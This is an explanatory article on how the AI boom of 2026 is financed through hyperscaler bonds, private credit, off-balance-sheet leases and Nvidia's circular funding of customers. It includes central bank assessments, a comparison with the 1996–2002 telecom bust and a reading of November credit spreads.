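A fall in AI shares makes it harder for an AI company to raise cash, because the company has to issue more shares to raise the same sum and lenders may take the fall as a warning. The fall does not by itself stop the company from repaying its loans.

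### From profits to debt

For years the largest technology companies built data centres with cash from their older businesses. In January 2026 *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, argued that the planned investment was too large to fund this way and that companies would have to borrow. By autumn, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at most hyperscalers.

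Bonds are the most visible part of this debt. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. That is about 8% of the year's new investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

Borrowing sped up just before the November midterms. In about a week, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $67 billion of bonds, according to *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), an article on 凤凰网. Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017, although Goldman Sachs had expected it to need no new debt that quarter. Goldman thinks some companies were borrowing early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend. It expects hyperscalers to sell another $440 billion of bonds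 in 2027, on top of about $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects.

The hyperscalers can easily afford the interest. At 6%, $305 billion of bonds costs about $18 billion a year, while Morgan Stanley expects four of the companies to generate $739 billion of operating cash flow in 2026. A credit problem is therefore unlikely to start with their bonds.

Other AI debt is harder to see. Some of it is private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. In a typical deal, an outside owner borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from rent that a hyperscaler has promised. Lichtenberg gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds yielded 6.58% and were rated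 A+, well within investment grade.

American accounting rules require a company to record a lease only once the asset comes into use, so promises to rent unfinished data centres don't appear as debt. The European Central Bank (ECB), the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have tried to add up such promises. Lichtenberg reports the first two banks' figures, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists what the Bank of England included.

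| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Eight, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic | Commitments off the balance sheet | More than $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Slightly more than $4 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Seven large technology companies | Leases that have not started, contracts to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, and guarantees of an asset's final value | More than $3 trillion |

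The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure includes ordinary debt and the ECB's does not, so the match between them is a coincidence. Neither sum is comparable to $4 trillion of bonds, because a company that commits to buying chips will receive chips for its money, and some of the companies in the ECB's sample have probably made commitments to one another. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Google and Amazon. But a company has to honour most of these commitments even if it loses its own customers, which is why the ECB calls the leases "debt-like in economic terms".

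Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. If a neocloud defaults, the lender can seize and sell the chips, but they may not be worth much by then. Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that the ECB found AI companies' debts often last longer than the useful life of the assets they finance, especially advanced chips. A company that takes out a ten-year loan to buy chips that last five years must replace them while it is still paying for the first set.

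### How one failure could spread

Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million five-year loan at 10% interest. It repays the loan in equal instalments of $21.1 million a year. It rents the chips to an AI developer for $30 million a year and spends $8 million a year on electricity and other running costs. After the loan payment, it has $0.9 million a year left in cash.

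1. The developer misses its revenue target. It has ordered more computing power than its customers will pay for, and investors hesitate to cover the difference.
2. It cuts its order, or threatens to leave unless the neocloud charges less. The neocloud's rent drops by 20%, to $24 million.
3. After running costs the neocloud has $16 million, which is $5.1 million less than its loan payment. If this happens two years into the loan, it still owes about $52 million. Its lender takes the chips and loses little if they sell for $50 million. If other lenders are selling chips too and the price is only $25 million, the lender loses more than half of what it is owed.
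4. Other lenders charge neoclouds higher rates and lend less against each chip. A neocloud with $20 million of its own can buy $100 million of chips when lenders cover 80% of the price, but only $50 million when they cover 60%.
5. Chip orders fall. Chipmakers earn less, their shares drop, and they have less money to support other neoclouds and developers, some of which then reach step 2 themselves.

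This chain stops early if another customer wants the computing power. When OpenAI's revenue fell behind target in late 2026, Anthropic was still paying high short-term prices for extra capacity, so a neocloud that lost one developer as a customer had a fair chance of finding another. Lenders can also give a struggling neocloud more time to repay, which is often cheaper than selling its chips in a weak market.

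A share price fall is therefore most likely to turn into a credit problem if revenue falls short across the whole industry. This is less likely if local opposition to data centres slows construction, because computing power would then be scarce, and the owners of finished sites could charge more and repay their loans. A neocloud with a half-built data centre could still default if the slowdown stopped it from finishing.

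### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customers money that they use to buy its products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. No cash has come from outside the two companies, but the sales look like demand for AI to other investors.

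Such deals are legal, and suppliers in many industries make them. Carmakers, for instance, lend to people who buy their cars. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the money it put in and future sales to that customer.

Nvidia has invested more than $100 billion in the past few years through shareholdings and other support for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨”*). On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would be stricter about future investments, commitments and guarantees. Customers without an investment-grade rating, including listed neoclouds, would first have to find buyers for the computing power. According to *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), Jensen Huang had already begun to cut back before he resigned, so the change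 probably outlasted Kress's brief time in charge.

Nvidia's existing exposure was still growing when Kress spoke. Park's iNews24 article *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter, but the most it could lose on financial guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. The neocloud commitments take effect only if the neocloud raises the money for its equipment and gets the data centre running, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them.

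At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns $118 billion in less than six months, so it could afford to pay on every guarantee. But its customers would be most likely to fail when demand for AI was weak, and Nvidia's profits would probably be falling then too.

Stricter checks should reduce Nvidia's future losses and make its sales a better guide to what people will really pay for AI. But in the short run, they could leave a neocloud that relied on Nvidia's guarantee unable to find another lender, even if no AI developer has missed a payment.

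### AI can succeed while its lenders lose money

A lender can usually get back at most its money plus interest, so if AI does better than anyone expected, the extra profit goes to shareholders. Lenders can lose money even while the use of AI is growing fast, because newer chips may do the same work more cheaply or too many companies may build data centres at once. Colliander reports that the ECB also sees a risk from cheaper AI models, which could take business from today's leaders.

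The American telecommunications industry went through something similar between 1996 and 2002. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2003) links the boom to high hopes for the internet and to a 1996 law that opened the industry to more competition. Yearly investment in communications equipment nearly doubled by 2000, then fell by roughly a third in two years.

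The companies were right that internet traffic would grow quickly. It roughly doubled each year in the late 1990s, but a popular claim at the time was that it doubled every hundred days, which would mean growing more than twelvefold a year. Several companies laid cables along the same routes, and the price of sending data collapsed.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. An investor later bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $407 million. WorldCom, a much larger company, went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting to accounting fraud, in what was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history.

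By common estimates, less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre was in use when the boom ended. Over the following years, online video and cloud computing filled much of the spare capacity. But new owners who had bought the networks cheaply could make money at prices that would have ruined the original builders. As a result, many of the people who had paid for the cables gained nothing from the internet's success.

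Equipment makers also funded their customers. In 2000 Lucent, the largest American supplier, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in financing, around a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's neocloud commitments and guarantees total $150 billion, or about a third of its yearly revenue at the latest rate. Nvidia is much better able to bear losses, since $150 billion is about seven months of its profit, while Lucent had promised more than its profit in any year.

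**Chips age much faster than fibre.** Buried fibre can last for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. If demand for AI took five years to catch up with supply, most of today's chips would be nearly worthless by then. The buildings and power connections would still be useful, but Goldman assumes that these and the land make up only 30% of the cost of a data centre. Lenders with a claim on chips would probably recover less after a long slump than lenders with a claim on fibre.

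One advantage of chips' short life is that a glut of computing power would shrink much faster than the glut of fibre did, so chipmakers would not have to wait as long for new orders. If chips last five years, about a fifth of them would wear out each year after companies stopped buying new ones.

Most of the fibre laid during the telecommunications boom was idle from the start, whereas AI companies in late 2026 were short of computing power. Many of the telecommunications companies that failed had little income besides their new networks. The neoclouds are in a similar position, but Microsoft and Alphabet have other sources of income.

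### What the central banks found

In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), the ECB compared AI borrowing with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles but did not call AI a bubble. The similarities include hidden obligations, circular revenue and borrowing by lenders outside the banking system. Another is that investors may not trust the credit ratings. The evidence is that hyperscalers pay more to borrow than other companies with the same rating, especially on long-term bonds.

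Banks have less to lose directly than they did in 2008. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which makes the comparison, concludes that euro-area banks have no material exposure to a correction in AI assets. They also have plenty of capital and good profits. Problem loans were at a record low of 2.2% in September, according to Colliander.

The ECB is more worried about investment funds and hedge funds. Colliander reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16–26% of the shares held by euro-area financial companies other than banks, and that funds have begun to buy AI companies' bonds too. Banks get some of their funding from these non-bank companies, so trouble at the funds could spread to banks. The ECB warned in May that private credit could also make financial stress worse if AI earned less than expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could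 Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone*.

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed to bet on AI, came close to collapse in July 2026. The money it managed fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, but the S&P 500 still reached a record in October. One large fund can evidently lose most of its money without causing a wider crisis, though the outcome might be different if many funds had to sell at once.

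The Bank of England reached a similar view in its November *Financial Stability Report*. It found that some hedge funds had made the swings in AI shares worse by reducing their borrowing, though little of this volatility had spread to other markets. The Bank thinks that in a more severe shock, selling by such funds could also put stress on the banks that lend to them. It expects AI companies to need more finance in 2027 and to raise it from more kinds of investor, so the November findings may soon be out of date.

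Aldasoro and colleagues thought in January that the risks to financial stability were moderate. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB conference, argues that the risks are lower because pension funds and insurers provide much of the money. Unlike bank depositors, who can withdraw their money overnight, a pension fund knows roughly when it will have to pay its members and can hold a loan for 20 years, so it is less likely to panic. Long-term lenders can still lose money, and a 20-year loan is a poor match for chips that last five years. Slok works for Apollo, which manages private credit and so has an interest in the argument.

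Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund is less reassured, and told the same conference that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews. For example, a neocloud might borrow 80% of the cost of its chips from a fund that has itself borrowed half the money it lends. If the neocloud's default costs the fund 25% of its loans, the fund's investors lose 50% of their money.

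### What bond prices showed in November

A credit spread is the extra yield that investors want for lending to a company instead of a government. Spreads widen when investors worry more about default, so they show whether the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 had turned into a credit problem.

On 1 September American investment-grade companies paid an average of 78 basis points more than the government to borrow, a spread close to the lowest in 25 years, according to Li's *信用市场表面平静，1万亿美元“错位”正在水下蔓延*, an article on Wallstreetcn. On 4 November, the day before the worst of that week's sell-off, the average was about 89 basis points, according to Goldman's figures.

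Investment-grade spreads then widened by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). A rise of that size lowers the price of a typical investment-grade bond by less than 1%. Spreads had been narrower than this level only about 23% of the time since the global financial crisis. At the end of 2008 they were above 600 basis points.

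The weakest companies were in much more trouble. Bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, paid over 1,200 basis points more than government bonds. A spread can be converted into a rough upper limit on the yearly chance of default:

Chance of default = spread/(1 − share of the loan that lenders recover)

If lenders recover 40% of a failed loan, a spread of 1,200 basis points implies up to a 20% chance of default each year, compared with 1.5% for a spread of 89. The true chances are probably lower, because part of the spread compensates investors for taking risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell. CCC companies come from many industries, so their high spread is only partly evidence about AI. But EconoTimes also reports that some distressed AI borrowers had an estimated chance of default above 60%.

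Investors had already become pickier about AI debt before the sell-off. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that in September they were cautious about AI companies' bonds but competed eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. By early November, highly rated AI companies had to offer about 18 basis points more on new bonds than on their existing ones, compared with less than 7 for other companies. On $25 billion of bonds, the difference adds about $28 million a year in interest, which is trivial for Microsoft. The difference partly reflects the quantity of AI bonds for sale, so it does not necessarily mean that investors expected defaults.

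ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy borrowing had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs, but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on government bond yields.

The November fall in shares therefore did not become a general credit problem. Investors kept lending to strong borrowers at slightly higher rates, but expected some weak ones to fail. This is better evidence about a short sell-off than about a long AI slowdown, because a neocloud with cash and signed contracts can survive a bad month but may not survive two years of falling rents. Low spreads also do not prove that lending is safe. Investment-grade spreads were also close to 90 basis points in early 2007, months before the credit crisis began.
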